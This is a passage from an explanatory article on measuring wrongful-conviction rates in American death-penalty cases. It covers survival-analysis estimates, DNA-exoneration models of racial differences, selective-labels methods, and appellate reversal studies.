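The calculation assumes that people who left death row were about as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, but Gross and colleagues think they were not. Lawyers and judges take the most care when an execution is close, so executed prisoners are probably less often innocent than the rest, which would make the 4.1% estimate too high. Doubts about guilt also help prisoners get off death row alive, so resentenced prisoners are probably more often innocent, which would make the estimate too low. Gross and colleagues expect the second effect to be stronger because nearly three times as many people had left through resentencing as through execution.

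They tested the 4.1% estimate with explicit assumptions. By 21.4 years after conviction, a person sentenced to death had a 2.2% chance of having been exonerated under threat of execution, a 23.8% chance of having been executed and a 48.3% chance of having been resentenced. If none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, and the resentenced ones would have had twice the 2.2% chance had they stayed on death row, the total is 2.2% + (0 × 23.8%) + (2 × 2.2% × 48.3%), which the paper gives as 4.4%. A multiplier of 1.77 instead of 2 gives 4.1%, so the estimate holds if about one in 26 of the resentenced prisoners would have been exonerated had they stayed on death row.

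Nobody has measured that multiplier. The evidence for it is what courts say about their own practice and a large number of anecdotes. The total falls to 3.3% with a multiplier of 1 and to 2.2% with a multiplier of zero. Both totals are probably too low because early departures from death row lower the 2.2% that they both include. A multiplier of zero would also mean that none of the resentenced prisoners was an innocent person whom more years of scrutiny would have cleared.

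Another objection, raised by Scalia, is that some people on the exoneration list are guilty. In the paper's simulations, the estimate was 3.7% if 10% of the exonerees were guilty and 3.3% if 20% were. At the time of the study, one such case was known, that of Timothy Hennis, and he was no longer on the list. Even if a fifth of the exonerees were guilty and none of the resentenced prisoners would have been exonerated, the estimate would be about 1.8%, some 65 times Scalia's figure.

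The estimate also leaves out innocent people who are never cleared. It assumes that every innocent prisoner with a plausible claim gets a legal campaign, and that every such campaign has succeeded by 21.4 years. At that point 216 prisoners were still on death row. If eleven of them were innocent, that would roughly offset the effect of 10% of the 107 exonerees being guilty. "At least 4.1%" is therefore a reasonable way to put the result, but the "at least" is a judgement about which biases are larger, and the confidence interval doesn't prove it.

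At the same rate of error, more than 50 of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 would have been innocent. Gross and colleagues think the number is lower, for the reason already given, but they are almost certain that several were innocent.

The paper's main text gives no estimate by race, although the method would allow one. An estimate for Black prisoners alone would rest on little more than half of the exonerations, so its confidence interval would be about a third wider relative to the estimate. Comparing it with an estimate for white prisoners would also require assuming, as comparisons based on the lists do, that innocent people of every race are equally likely to be exonerated.

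### DNA and capital rape-murders

The closest thing to an independent check is an older study, Risinger's *Innocents Convicted* (2007), which looked only at people sentenced to death between 1982 and 1989 for murders that included rape. In such cases the attacker often leaves biological material, so a DNA test years later can show whether the right person was convicted.

Risinger's numerator was the number of DNA exonerations in those cases, which had reached eleven by February 2006. For the denominator, he used a sample of 406 death sentences from the period to estimate how many were for rape-murder, then kept only the share of those cases, about two-thirds, in which he could expect usable DNA. That left somewhat more than 300 testable cases and a minimum error rate of 3.3%. He put the likely ceiling at around 5%.

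This range is close to the 4.1%, though the two studies used different methods. Risinger needed no assumption about people who left death row, and a DNA result is much better evidence of innocence than a dropped charge. But eleven exonerations is a small count, and by the usual formula for rare events it is compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 5.9%. There is also little reason to assume that rape-murder cases, where the killer may be a stranger and the identification unreliable, lead to wrongful convictions as often as robberies that end in a killing. DNA led to only 18 of the 142 death-row exonerations that Gross and colleagues had on record.

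### Much lower estimates for all convictions

Scalia's 0.027% came from the op-ed by Joshua Marquis, and National Geographic's *How Many People Are Wrongly Convicted* (2014) quotes the calculation behind it. Marquis started with the 340 exonerations that Samuel Gross had catalogued for 1989 to 2003. He supposed, to be generous, that the real number of innocent people was 4,000, and divided that by 15 million felony convictions. The 340 alone would have given 0.002%, so the figure does allow for undiscovered errors, and the 2014 paper is slightly unfair in describing it as a count of known exonerations.

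The allowance was a guess, however, and it doesn't fix the problem of including felonies other than murder and rape in the denominator. Those felonies added almost nothing to the 340 exonerations, so multiplying by twelve still leaves them with almost no errors. Known exonerations alone account for 1.6% of death sentences, nearly sixty times Marquis's rate even with his allowance.

In 2018, the law professor Paul Cassell made a more careful argument for a low rate in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate*. His estimate combines how often trials convict the innocent, how wrongful convictions divide between trials and guilty pleas, and what share of cases end in a plea. For example, if 1% of trial convictions are wrong and trials produce 5% of all convictions, then 10,000 convictions include 500 from trials, five of them wrong. If half of all wrongful convictions come from trials,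 pleas add another five, and the overall rate is 0.1%. If only a fifth come from trials, the overall rate is 0.25%. Using his own inputs, Cassell tentatively estimated a range of 0.016% to 0.062%, which includes Scalia's number.

Cassell is right that we can't learn much about the whole system from an error rate for murder trials, and Gross and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to other crimes. They suspect that capital cases go wrong more often than most because police and prosecutors press on with weak evidence when someone has been killed. The two estimates can both be true. Courts passed about 230 death sentences a year in the period of the study. If 4.1% were wrong, that is roughly ten wrongful convictions a year out of about a million convictions, which adds only 0.001 percentage points to the overall error rate.

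Cassell's range has a different weakness, which is that it seems too low given the number of known exonerations. It implies between 160 and 620 wrongful convictions out of a million felony convictions a year, and the National Registry of Exonerations lists about 150 exonerations in a recent year. If the bottom of the range were right, the authorities would be finding nearly every wrongful conviction, and if the top were right, they would be finding about a quarter. Both are hard to believe when almost nobody reexamines guilty pleas and even death-row cases had a discovery rate of about 38%. The comparison is rough, because the people exonerated in one year were convicted in many earlier ones.

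In response, George Thomas's *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?* used a new source, the claims that prisoners and former prisoners had brought to North Carolina's Innocence Inquiry Commission, the state body that found the DNA match in the McCollum and Brown case. Thomas agreed that earlier estimates tend to be too high, but his estimate of 0.125% to 0.5% is about eight times Cassell's at both ends. Cassell (2018) replied that the North Carolina figure was somewhat too high, added a calculation for Utah, and stressed that both his and Thomas's estimates were well below the conventional view. The Office of Justice Programs' *Wrongful Convictions* gives one version of that view, reporting that research commonly puts the rate at under 5% of all convictions.

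Thomas's data also have a gap, because some innocent people never apply. Someone who took a plea for a short sentence and went home has little reason to spend years on an application, and someone who thinks no one will listen won't apply either. A low number of claims could therefore mean that few people were innocent or that few innocent people thought a claim was worth making. The evidence for ordinary felonies isn't enough to tell which.

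### California's 548 commutations

On November 5, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California moved to commute the sentences of everyone facing execution in the state, 529 men and 19 women, to life without parole. If the move succeeds, it will be the largest mass commutation of death sentences in American history, according to *Gavin Newsom Issues Commutations for All 548 Californians Facing Execution* (Chammah and Castellano, 2026). Only about 440 people on death row nationwide had received commutations since 1972.

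Newsom's reasons were mainly moral. In an open letter quoted in *Newsom Commutes Sentences of All CA Death Row Inmates* (2026), he called state-sanctioned killing "incompatible with California's values" and said that an imperfect legal system could not execute people and remain just. He did not argue that any particular prisoner was innocent. In *Statement From Executive Director Christina Swarns on the Commutation of Death Sentences* (2026), the Innocence Project welcomed the decision because nobody in California would now be executed for someone else's crime, and noted that six people sentenced to death there have been exonerated since 1989.

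In early December the commutations could still be blocked. *Blanket commutations and twice-convicted felons* (At the Lectern, 2024) explains that under the state constitution, a governor can grant clemency to someone with two felony convictions only if at least four justices of the California Supreme Court agree. More than half of the 548 prisoners have two such convictions. *Prosecutors ask California Supreme Court to halt Newsom’s death penalty commutations* (Duara, 2026) reports that on November 16 the district attorneys of 29 counties asked the court to stop the whole plan. They say Newsom broke the law by giving victims no opportunity to be heard. Newsom answers that the notice rules apply only when a prisoner has asked for clemency, and none of these prisoners had. Prosecutors can still seek new death sentences, but on December 3 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he would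 no longer defend the death penalty law in court. According to *California AG Follows Newsom Away From Death Penalty Voters Chose to Keep* (Paoletto, 2026), his reason was racial disparity in death sentencing, which is a separate issue from innocence.

For an innocent person among the 548, the commutation removes the risk of execution and, if the 2014 study is right, most of the chance of going free. If 4.1% of the group were innocent, that would be about 22 people, although the true number may be lower because the courts have already cleared some of the innocent. An 87% drop in the chance of going free may overstate the change in California, which has not executed anyone since January 2006. Newsom halted executions in 2019, and the state later moved its condemned prisoners into ordinary prisons. The fear of an imminent execution had faded long before the commutations, but the prisoners still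 had death sentences and the legal help that comes with them.

Because the plan would commute all 548 sentences on the same day, these removals from death row would be unrelated to guilt, as survival analysis requires. Judges who resentence prisoners one at a time may instead pick out the doubtful cases, which the multiplier of 1.77 is meant to allow for. A simple count of exonerations per death sentence could still mislead. If California records fewer exonerations in the 2030s, its count will look like that of a state whose juries made few mistakes.

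### When the appeals stop

An organisation that counts a classifier's errors from complaints can be misled in the same way. Suppose a bank's software closes 10,000 accounts a month for suspected fraud, and 400 of them belong to honest customers. Staff read every appeal and reopen 100 of those accounts, so the recorded false discovery rate is 1%, a quarter of the true 4%. The bank then cuts its appeals staff and shortens the deadline, and the number of reopened accounts falls by 87%, to 13, which lowers the recorded rate to 0.13%. The software still closes 400 honest customers' accounts every month, but a manager who looks only at the recorded rate will think it has greatly improved.

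For the survival calculation, the bank would have needed monthly records of how many flagged customers could still appeal, and of when and why the others had lost the chance. Dividing the reopened accounts by the customers still able to appeal would keep a change in the appeals process from being mistaken for a change in the software. Even then, the result would be right only if the customers who dropped out were wrongly flagged about as often as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues could at least argue about the direction of that bias because federal records gave the reason each prisoner left death row, whereas a complaint log has no entry for a customer who gave up before complaining.

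## More errors or more discovery: why recorded errors cannot settle the racial difference alone

The number of recorded errors equals the number of errors made multiplied by the share discovered. Suppose courts convict 1,000 people in each of two groups. In Group A, 40 are innocent and the authorities eventually clear a quarter of them. In Group B, 20 are innocent and the authorities clear half. Both groups have ten recorded exonerations, even though a conviction in Group A is twice as likely to be wrong.

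Unequal discovery can also make equal error rates look unequal. The recorded rates are 2.7% for Black prisoners and 1.7% for everyone else. If the authorities found half of the innocent people on death row in each group, about 5.4% of Black prisoners and 3.4% of the others were innocent. But if 4.1% of each group was innocent, the authorities found about two-thirds of the innocent Black prisoners and two-fifths of the other innocent prisoners. The recorded rates are equally consistent with both explanations.

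Discovering a wrongful death sentence can depend on a single event. Levon Jones, a Black man whom the ACLU represented, received a death sentence for the 1987 murder of a white man. In 2007 the key witness admitted that much of her testimony was "simply not true", and the prosecutor dropped the charges while insisting that the trial had been fair. If she had kept quiet, every ratio that uses the lists would count his sentence as correct.

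### A model of DNA exonerations

Two economists turned this multiplication into a statistical model. Bjerk and Helland (2020), in *What Can DNA Exonerations Tell Us about Racial Differences in Wrongful-Conviction Rates*, used DNA exonerations because a DNA test can establish innocence almost beyond doubt. For people of one race convicted of one crime in a given state and year, the model is

expected DNA exonerations = *p* × *π* × *C*

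Here *C* is the number of people convicted, *π* is the share of them who are innocent (the false discovery rate), and *p* is the chance that DNA evidence clears an innocent prisoner. For DNA to clear someone, the real attacker must have left biological material, the police must have kept it, the test must exclude the prisoner and a court must accept the result. Official records give the numbers of convictions and exonerations, but nobody knows *p* or *π*. The model covers only cases in which someone else committed the crime. A DNA test could do little for Robert Roberson, whose experts say his daughter died of pneumonia.

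Bjerk and Helland then let race affect both unknowns. The share of innocent people among Black convicts is e^β₁ times the share among white convicts from the same state and year. An innocent Black convict's chance of a DNA exoneration is e^β₂ times an innocent white convict's. Multiplying the two effects and taking logarithms gives an equation that a regression can fit to the counts:

ln(expected exonerations) = (β₁ + β₂) × Black + state effect + year effect + ln *C*

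"Black" is 1 for Black convicts and 0 for white ones. The regression can estimate the sum β₁ + β₂ but not β₁ or β₂ separately. If the sum is 1, Black convicts may be 2.7 times as likely as white convicts to be innocent, with innocent convicts of both races equally likely to be cleared. Or the two groups may be equally likely to be innocent, with innocent Black convicts 2.7 times as likely to be cleared. Collecting more data of the same kind would not show which is true, so estimating β₁ requires assuming a value for β₂.

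The exonerations came from the National Registry of Exonerations, which at the time listed 425 based on DNA, 196 of them for rape and 182 for murder. Conviction counts came from federal records of people entering state prisons. Bjerk and Helland used only convictions from 1983 to 1997, because a DNA exoneration often takes more than a decade and later cases might still be in progress. They also left out states with no DNA exonerations for the crime in question.

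For rape, the sum was 1.01, so Black convicts had 2.74 times as many DNA exonerations per conviction as white convicts. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 4.4. For murder, the sum was −0.29, a ratio of 0.75 with an interval of about 0.4 to 1.5, so the data are consistent with no difference. In an early draft of the article, Bjerk and Helland (2018) worked out what these results imply about wrongful convictions under various assumptions about discovery. The table gives their figures, plus a top row calculated from the same estimates.

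| If an innocent Black convict's chance of a DNA exoneration, relative to an innocent white convict's, is | Black convicts' wrongful-conviction rate for rape, as a multiple of white convicts' | The same for murder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (equal discovery) | 2.74 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 1.84 | 0.50 |
| 1.75 | 1.57 | 0.43 |

The rape result holds under most of these assumptions. In a later draft, Bjerk and Helland (2019) find that the difference stays statistically significant unless innocent Black convicts are more than 1.5 times as likely to be cleared as innocent white convicts. The estimated difference would disappear only if they were 2.74 times as likely. For murder, the direction of the difference depends on the assumption. Black convicts have a significantly lower rate of wrongful conviction if innocent Black convicts are about 1.5 times as likely to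 be cleared, and a significantly higher rate, by a looser standard of significance, if innocent white convicts are about 2.4 times as likely to be cleared.

Wrongful rape convictions seem unlikely to be discovered much more often when the prisoner is Black. The founders of the Innocence Project have written that in 75% of its cases somebody had lost or destroyed the biological evidence, and there is no obvious reason why less of it would be lost when the prisoner was Black. The extra errors plausibly come from witness identification, because white witnesses are particularly prone to error when they identify Black strangers. Witness identification played a part in 83% of the rape convictions of Black DNA exonerees and 72% of those of white ones, but in fewer than a quarter of the murder convictions of either race. Gross and colleagues found a similar racial difference in the Registry's 2022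 report, using prison figures and no model. They estimated that a Black prisoner serving time for sexual assault is more than three times as likely to be innocent as a white one. Both figures mostly describe old convictions, because police now routinely test DNA before trial.

Murder is harder to assess because DNA helps mainly in rape-murders, which are uncommon. About 60% of DNA exonerations for murder also involved a rape, but in a federal sample of 1,273 people charged with murder, only eight also faced a rape charge. In a hypothetical example, courts have convicted equal numbers of Black and white people of murder, and 1,000 in each group are innocent. Among the innocent, 40 white prisoners and 20 Black prisoners were convicted of a rape-murder. If DNA clears half of those prisoners and nobody else, there will be 20 white exonerees and 10 Black ones, even though courts wrongly convicted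 the same number of people in each group. No available data show how common rape-murder cases are among innocent prisoners of each race.

Bjerk and Helland became less sure about murder as they revised the article. In 2018 they thought it quite plausible that the wrongful-conviction rate for murder was roughly equal across races. In the 2019 draft they described themselves as "far less certain", and in the abstract of the published version they wrote that what DNA exonerations can reveal about murder is "much more limited".

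### Why the Registry finds a gap in murder cases

The Registry's ratio of 1.8 between Black people and everyone else convicted of murder is above the whole interval that Bjerk and Helland found. The Registry counts every kind of exoneration, and DNA tests play no part in most murder cases, but that seems to explain only part of the difference. When Bjerk and Helland ran their regression on all exonerations, the murder ratio rose only to 0.95, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.4. The rape ratio stayed large, at 2.3.

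The classification of Hispanic prisoners doesn't explain the gap either. Bjerk and Helland included them in their Black and white categories because the prison records were unreliable on ethnicity. Their white group is therefore closer to the Registry's "everyone else" than to its white group.

Geography probably matters more. Bjerk and Helland allow for differences between states, while the Registry's ratio pools the whole country. Suppose State X exonerates 4 of every 1,000 people convicted of murder, whatever their race, and State Y exonerates 1. Each has 10,000 such convicts, 60% of them Black in State X and 30% in State Y. State X will have 24 Black exonerees and 16 others, and State Y will have 3 and 7. Across both states, 27 of 9,000 Black convicts and 23 of 11,000 others are exonerated. The Black exoneration rate is 1.4 times the rate for others, even though race makes no difference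 within either state.

The regression is right to remove that 1.4 if State X has more exonerations because its lawyers and prosecutors look harder for wrongful convictions. In that case the pooled ratio is misleading, and Bjerk and Helland's method corrects it. But if the reason is that its police extract more false confessions, as Chicago detectives did, then Black people really are wrongly convicted more often because of where they live, and the correction hides part of the harm.

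Bjerk and Helland's study also predates many of the recent exonerations that came from conviction integrity units. Of the 181 murder exonerees in the Registry's report who had spent 25 years or more in prison, 68% were Black. Without those 181 people, the ratio of 1.8 would fall to about 1.6. The Registry's one-day prison count also overrepresents people with long sentences, whereas Bjerk and Helland count everyone who entered prison in a given year.

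Rerunning the regression with exonerations from the past few years, with and without the state effects, would show how much of the disagreement comes from dates and places. It would still estimate only the sum of race's effects on error and on discovery. Separating them requires evidence from cases that somebody checked whether or not the prisoner had a lawyer or a promising claim.

### What waiting times say about discovery

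The best available clue about whether discovery differs by race is how long exonerations take. Bjerk and Helland reason that if lawyers and judges reviewed Black convicts' cases at a higher rate each year, they would find the innocent sooner, and Black exonerees would have shorter waits.

Among people exonerated by DNA after a murder conviction, Black exonerees waited about 2.3 years longer than white exonerees, and the gap was still 2.1 years after adjusting for region and year of conviction. In rape cases, the same adjustments reduced the gap from 1.9 years to 0.6, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

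Misconduct doesn't account for the difference in murder cases. The gap is two years among exonerees with no known misconduct and two and a half years among those with known misconduct (19.1 years for Black exonerees and 16.6 for white ones). These similar gaps make a general advantage for innocent Black prisoners less plausible.

Average waits are still a poor substitute for a discovery rate. Suppose two groups each have 100 innocent prisoners. In the first, the authorities clear ten people after ten years and then stop looking. In the second, they also clear ten after ten years, but a new prosecutor reopens old files and clears ten more after thirty. The second group's average wait is 20 years, twice the first group's, and its discovery rate is also twice as high. Conviction integrity units may have had this effect for Black prisoners in a few big cities, raising both the number of exonerations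 and the average wait.

Sentence length could also affect discovery, because a prisoner who goes home after eight years has less reason to keep fighting and fewer people willing to help. Bjerk and Helland found that Black and white people entering prison for the same crime had similar sentences, but they had no figures for the innocent alone. In the Registry's report, Black murder exonerees with sentences shorter than life had received 35 years on average, compared with 28 for white exonerees. If innocent prisoners in general show the same pattern, those who are Black have had more time in which to be cleared.

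Justin Brooks, who directed the California Innocence Project, told Bjerk and Helland that his organisation's review of cases was "color blind". His account is useful evidence of how one group of lawyers chooses cases, but it can't show which prisoners write to them. Any study of time to exoneration is also limited, because it includes only people who were eventually cleared. A direct measure would have to include innocent people who were never cleared, and there is no list of them.

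### Comparing exonerated prisoners with executed ones

Several studies of death row have tried to get around the missing list by comparing released prisoners with executed ones. Harmon (2001), in *Predictors of Miscarriages of Justice in Capital Cases*, matched executed prisoners with 76 people who had been released from death row between 1970 and 1998 because of doubts about their guilt. Harmon then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a case changes the odds of an outcome, to find what distinguished the two groups.

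*Race for Your Life* (Harmon, 2004) extended the comparison to 82 released prisoners and looked at the race of the defendant and the victim together. Bjerk and Helland describe its findings as consistent with non-white defendants being more likely to have a conviction overturned if the victim was white, while the victim's race makes no such difference for white defendants.

Gross and O'Brien used a random sample of executed prisoners in their 2008 article, whereas Harmon had used a matched group. Matching removes any difference in the features used to pair the cases, but a random sample keeps those differences, so it can show how the exonerated differ from executed prisoners as a whole.

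In both designs, a feature that is more common among released prisoners may be a sign that they were innocent or that innocence was easier to prove. Suppose that white-victim cases make up a larger share of releases than of executions. Juries may have made more mistakes in those cases, perhaps because witnesses misidentified strangers. Alternatively, lawyers and reporters may have given those cases more attention. Using executed prisoners as the comparison is also a problem because a state's decision about whom to execute may depend on the victim's race.

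*Too Late for Luck* (Harmon and Lofquist, 2005) came closer to studying discovery on its own by comparing 81 exonerated people with 16 people executed despite strong evidence of innocence. If everyone in the study was innocent, whatever separates the groups must have affected the chance of being cleared, not the chance of being innocent. Allegations of perjury and multiple types of evidence were among the features that predicted whether a person was exonerated or executed.

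Sixteen executions are very few for such an analysis, and judging two or three of them differently could change the result. The 16 prisoners also had enough evidence in their favour for researchers to find them later. An innocent prisoner whose case attracted no attention before or after the execution belongs to neither group. The discovery rate therefore leaves out such prisoners, which is a serious gap.

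### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem with classifiers and call it selective labels. A label is the right answer for one case, and labels are selective when the right answer becomes known only for some of the people judged, who are not a random sample. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant commits an offence before trial only if a judge releases the defendant. If a risk score leads a judge to detain someone who would not have offended, the false positive is not recorded.

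A bank has the same problem, because it finds out who repays only among the people it lends to. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equal results for two groups among people with known outcomes do not guarantee equal results for everyone. In the simplest case, the result being compared is the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. A bank that calculates this share from its own borrowers will always get 100% for both groups, because every borrower got a loan, even if it turned away half of the creditworthy applicants in one group and hardly any in the other.

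#### Filling in the missing answers

One remedy is imputation, which means using a model to predict each missing answer and then treating the prediction as if it were true. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how this distorts a comparison between groups. For the share of creditworthy people, the result is

measured gap = true gap + (*r*₁ × *ε*₁ − *r*₀ × *ε*₀)

where *r* is the share of a group that the bank rejects and *ε* is the model's average error among those rejected. Suppose that 70% of applicants in both groups are creditworthy, and the model underestimates the share by 10 percentage points among rejected applicants of either group. The bank rejects 50% of one group and 20% of the other. The measured share comes out 5 points too low in the first case (65%) and 2 points too low in the other (68%), so the bank sees a gap of 3 points that doesn't exist. With different errors, the same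 effect could hide a real gap.

Valdrighi and colleagues also prove that the true gap stays within a chosen limit if the measured gap and the distortion are each no more than half of it. A bank could therefore guarantee a gap of at most 4 points by keeping both within 2. The distortion is hard to measure because it depends on the model's errors among people whose answers nobody knows. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate those errors from accepted applicants, giving more weight to the ones who most resemble rejected applicants, and add a margin for uncertainty. They then built an algorithm that makes lending-type decisions under these conditions. In partly simulated environments, it was about as fair and profitable as an algorithm that could see every true answer.

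The method depends on the bank having accepted some people like those it now rejects, and the algorithm encourages such exploratory decisions. A lender can afford a few bad loans to learn from, but a court would learn little by carrying out some of its death sentences, because an execution does not reveal whether the prisoner was guilty.

#### Assuming the worst

Another approach calculates the lowest and highest possible error rates without assuming anything about the missing answers. Suppose a bank has closed 1,000 accounts in each of two groups for suspected fraud. In Group A, investigators have settled 700 cases and found 70 mistakes. In Group B, they have settled 900 and found 54. Among settled cases, the false discovery rate is 10% for Group A and 6% for Group B, so the software appears to treat Group A worse if we ignore the unsettled cases.

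But 300 cases in Group A are unsettled. If all 300 were closed correctly, the group has 70 mistakes in 1,000 cases, or 7%. If all were closed wrongly, it has 370, or 37%. For Group B the range runs from 54 mistakes to 154, or 5.4% to 15.4%. The ranges overlap, so either group could have the higher rate. The width of each range equals the share of that group's cases still unsettled.

If investigators settled all but 20 cases in each group and found mistakes at the same rates as before, the error rate would be between 9.8% and 11.8% for Group A and between 5.9% and 7.9% for Group B. Group A's rate would then be higher however the remaining cases turned out. Checking a random sample of unsettled cases would usually take less work than checking nearly all of them.

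Worst-case ranges are almost useless for death sentences because the lists supply only the lower limits, and without further assumptions the upper limit is close to 100% for every group. Bjerk and Helland's table is a compromise between a worst-case range and a single guess, because it shows how the answer changes with an explicit assumption about discovery.

#### When the worst case still gives an answer

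Liu and colleagues show that worst-case reasoning can sometimes settle the narrower question of whether a rule better than the current one exists. This matters in US employment law, where an employer may have to replace a selection procedure if an alternative would serve its purposes with less discriminatory impact.

The method assumes that the current algorithm was right in every case where the correct answer is missing, which is the least favorable assumption for any replacement. Suppose a new algorithm would change the decision for 150 people in one group. The correct answer is known for 120 of them, and the new algorithm is right about 80 and the current one about 40, so the new one makes 40 fewer mistakes on those cases. Even if the current algorithm was right about all 30 of the others, the new one still makes 10 fewer mistakes overall.

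If a rival passes this test for both groups and does not widen the gap between how often they are flagged, it is better whatever the missing answers turn out to be. Liu and colleagues prove that when the current rule fails their test, they can construct a single such rival that works for all possible answers. The proof covers yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in how often the groups are flagged. It also requires some known answers of both kinds for practically every type of person in the data, so it does not apply if the outcome is never known for people with a certain profile. The October 2026 draft is theoretical, and the software and applications to real data are still in development.

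To get exact figures instead of ranges, Liu and colleagues must make the stronger assumption that answers are missing at random once the recorded facts about each person are taken into account. That assumption fails if a judge releases a defendant because of something said in court that nobody entered in the data, or if a governor commutes a death sentence because of private doubts about the prisoner's guilt.

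## Reversals on appeal as a measure of error

Exonerations depend on somebody taking up the prisoner's case, while direct appeal is automatic in most states. There are also thousands of reversals, enough for researchers to break them down by race. But courts can reverse a death sentence without doubting the prisoner's guilt, and the number of reversals depends on the judges as well as the trials.

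Liebman, Fagan and West (2000) made the largest count in *A Broken System*. No central record of American death sentences existed, so they spent nine years searching published court opinions and checking them against a death-row census by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation. They found about 5,760 death sentences from 1973 to 1995. They counted an error only if a court set aside the conviction or sentence because of it, so their count leaves out errors that judges called harmless.

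### From 41% to 68%

State high courts completed the direct appeal in 4,578 of these cases and reversed 1,885 of them (41%). State post-conviction courts then threw out at least a tenth of the death sentences that had survived. Federal judges finished habeas review in 599 of the remaining cases and reversed 237 (40%). At these rates, courts would reverse 41 of every 100 death sentences on direct appeal, about 6 of the remaining 59 in state post-conviction review, and 21 of the remaining 53 in federal habeas review, for a total of 68. In cases without a death sentence, the same three reviews found serious error less than 15% of the time.

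The 68% is a projection. *A broken system* (Gelman, Liebman and colleagues, 2003), a later statistical analysis, reports that courts had reversed 40% of all the death sentences by 1995 and that more than half were still in the appeals process. Latzer and Cauthen (2001) argued in *Another Recount* that the right figure was 52%. Dividing the 2,370 reversals at all three stages by the 4,578 sentences that had been through direct appeal gives the same figure. But that calculation counts every sentence still awaiting federal review as upheld, much as the 1.6% exoneration figure counts everyone not yet cleared as guilty.

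The 68% figure is instead based on the assumption that the waiting cases would turn out like the 599 that federal judges had already decided. That is more realistic, but it probably overstates how many of the later sentences would be reversed. Gelman and colleagues found that federal judges reversed later death sentences less often than earlier ones, as they had expected, because the Supreme Court was steadily narrowing the judges' power to reverse.

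### Legal error and innocence

In a sample of 829 direct-appeal reversals, Gelman and colleagues found one in which a court excluded sound evidence because the police had no warrant. People who think appeals drag on too long often say that courts reverse death sentences on technicalities, and this kind of case is their usual example. In the two later stages of review, incompetent defence lawyers accounted for about a third of reversals, and misconduct by police or prosecutors and faulty instructions to jurors for about a fifth each.

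Most of these errors were serious, but that doesn't mean the prisoners were innocent. Of the reversals on direct appeal, 42% overturned the murder verdict, 17% overturned only the finding that the murder was of a kind that allows a death sentence, and 41% affected only the choice between death and prison.

Retrials give a better idea of how many prisoners were innocent. Liebman and colleagues traced what happened after 301 state post-conviction reversals. About 18% of the prisoners were sentenced to death again, 75% received a lesser sentence, and 22 (7%) were acquitted. If the same shares applied to every reversal, about five in 100 people sentenced to death would eventually be acquitted. That is probably an overestimate, because acquittals are likely to be more common after post-conviction review, where new evidence comes in, than after a direct appeal about, say, jury selection. In the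 federal records behind the 4.1% estimate, only about 4% of the people whom courts or governors had taken off death row were exonerees.

In an earlier criticism, *Capital Appeals Revisited*, Latzer and Cauthen (2000) focused on the difference between guilt and sentence, and calculated that courts set aside only about 27% of capital convictions. Liebman, Fagan and West (2000) replied in *Death Matters* that a verdict "wrong by the margin of a person's life is essentially wrong." They also wrote that the split between conviction errors and sentencing errors depends partly on state procedure. Some states decide in the guilt phase whether a killing was first-degree murder, and others decide it in the penalty phase, so the same mistake would count as a conviction error in California and a sentencing error in Texas.

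Both replies are reasonable, and they support using the 68% to measure how many death sentences were unreliable. But the figure is many times too high as an estimate of how often juries convicted innocent people.

### Strict and lenient judges

From 1979 to 1986, when Rose Bird was chief justice, the California Supreme Court reversed 55 of the 66 death sentences it reviewed (83%). Voters then removed her, and under her successor, Malcolm Lucas, the court reversed only 31 of 205 (15%). California's trials can't have improved that much in a few years.

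Virginia's reversal rate was less than a quarter of the national average. Liebman and colleagues could not tell whether Virginia's trials were better or its courts were more tolerant of error. They list Earl Washington, a Virginia prisoner, among several people who proved to be innocent or probably innocent after their death sentences had passed every review.

Still, judges' hostility to the death penalty can't explain the national figure. State judges ordered about 90% of the reversals, and nearly all of those judges faced election by voters who mostly supported executions.

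### A test that compares victims

Comparing reversal rates for Black and white defendants would not show whether trial courts were biased. If Black defendants have worse lawyers on average, the evidence in their cases may be less reliable, and even an unbiased court would make more mistakes in them. *A Test of Racial Bias in Capital Sentencing* (Alesina and La Ferrara, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing cases by the race of the victim.

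In their model, a trial court wants to avoid two mistakes: sentencing someone to death who doesn't deserve it, and sparing someone who does. The weight the court gives each mistake determines how strong the evidence must be before it passes a death sentence. A court that puts less weight on the first mistake will accept weaker evidence, and a larger share of its death sentences will be wrong. In the model, higher courts catch these errors, so the reversal rate is the false discovery rate for death sentences.

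Alesina and La Ferrara then hold the defendant's race fixed. They assume that among minority defendants, the strength of the evidence and the share who deserve death do not depend on whether the victim was white. Under that assumption, only the trial court's weights can make the reversal rate differ between cases with white victims and other cases. If the weights do not depend on race, the rates should be equal. If higher courts reverse more of the death sentences for killing white people, the trial courts must have accepted weaker evidence in those cases.

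A court might also value white victims more. It would then accept weaker evidence against white defendants too, and reversals would be more common in white-victim cases for defendants of every race. If the difference in reversal rates between white-victim and minority-victim cases goes one way for minority defendants and the other way for white defendants, the court must be responding to the combination of the defendant's race and the victim's race.

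Liebman and colleagues' data did not include anyone's race. In the longer working-paper version, Alesina and La Ferrara (2011) describe starting with 4,416 direct appeals and 531 federal habeas cases and looking up the race of each defendant and victim. They used legal databases, prison and FBI records, and calls to police officers and defence lawyers. This gave them 3,717 usable direct appeals and about 510 habeas cases, with the following reversal rates.

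| Review | Defendant | At least one white victim | No white victim | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal | Minority | 37.7% | 34.7% | +3.0 |
| Direct appeal | White | 37.3% | 39.5% | −2.2 |
| Federal habeas | Minority | 37.5% | 28.4% | +9.1 |
| Federal habeas | White | 35.8% | 47.1% | −11.3 |

The differences for white defendants are not statistically significant. In Southern states, the habeas gap for minority defendants was 15 percentage points (38.7% versus 23.2%), and Alesina and La Ferrara conclude that the bias exists only there.

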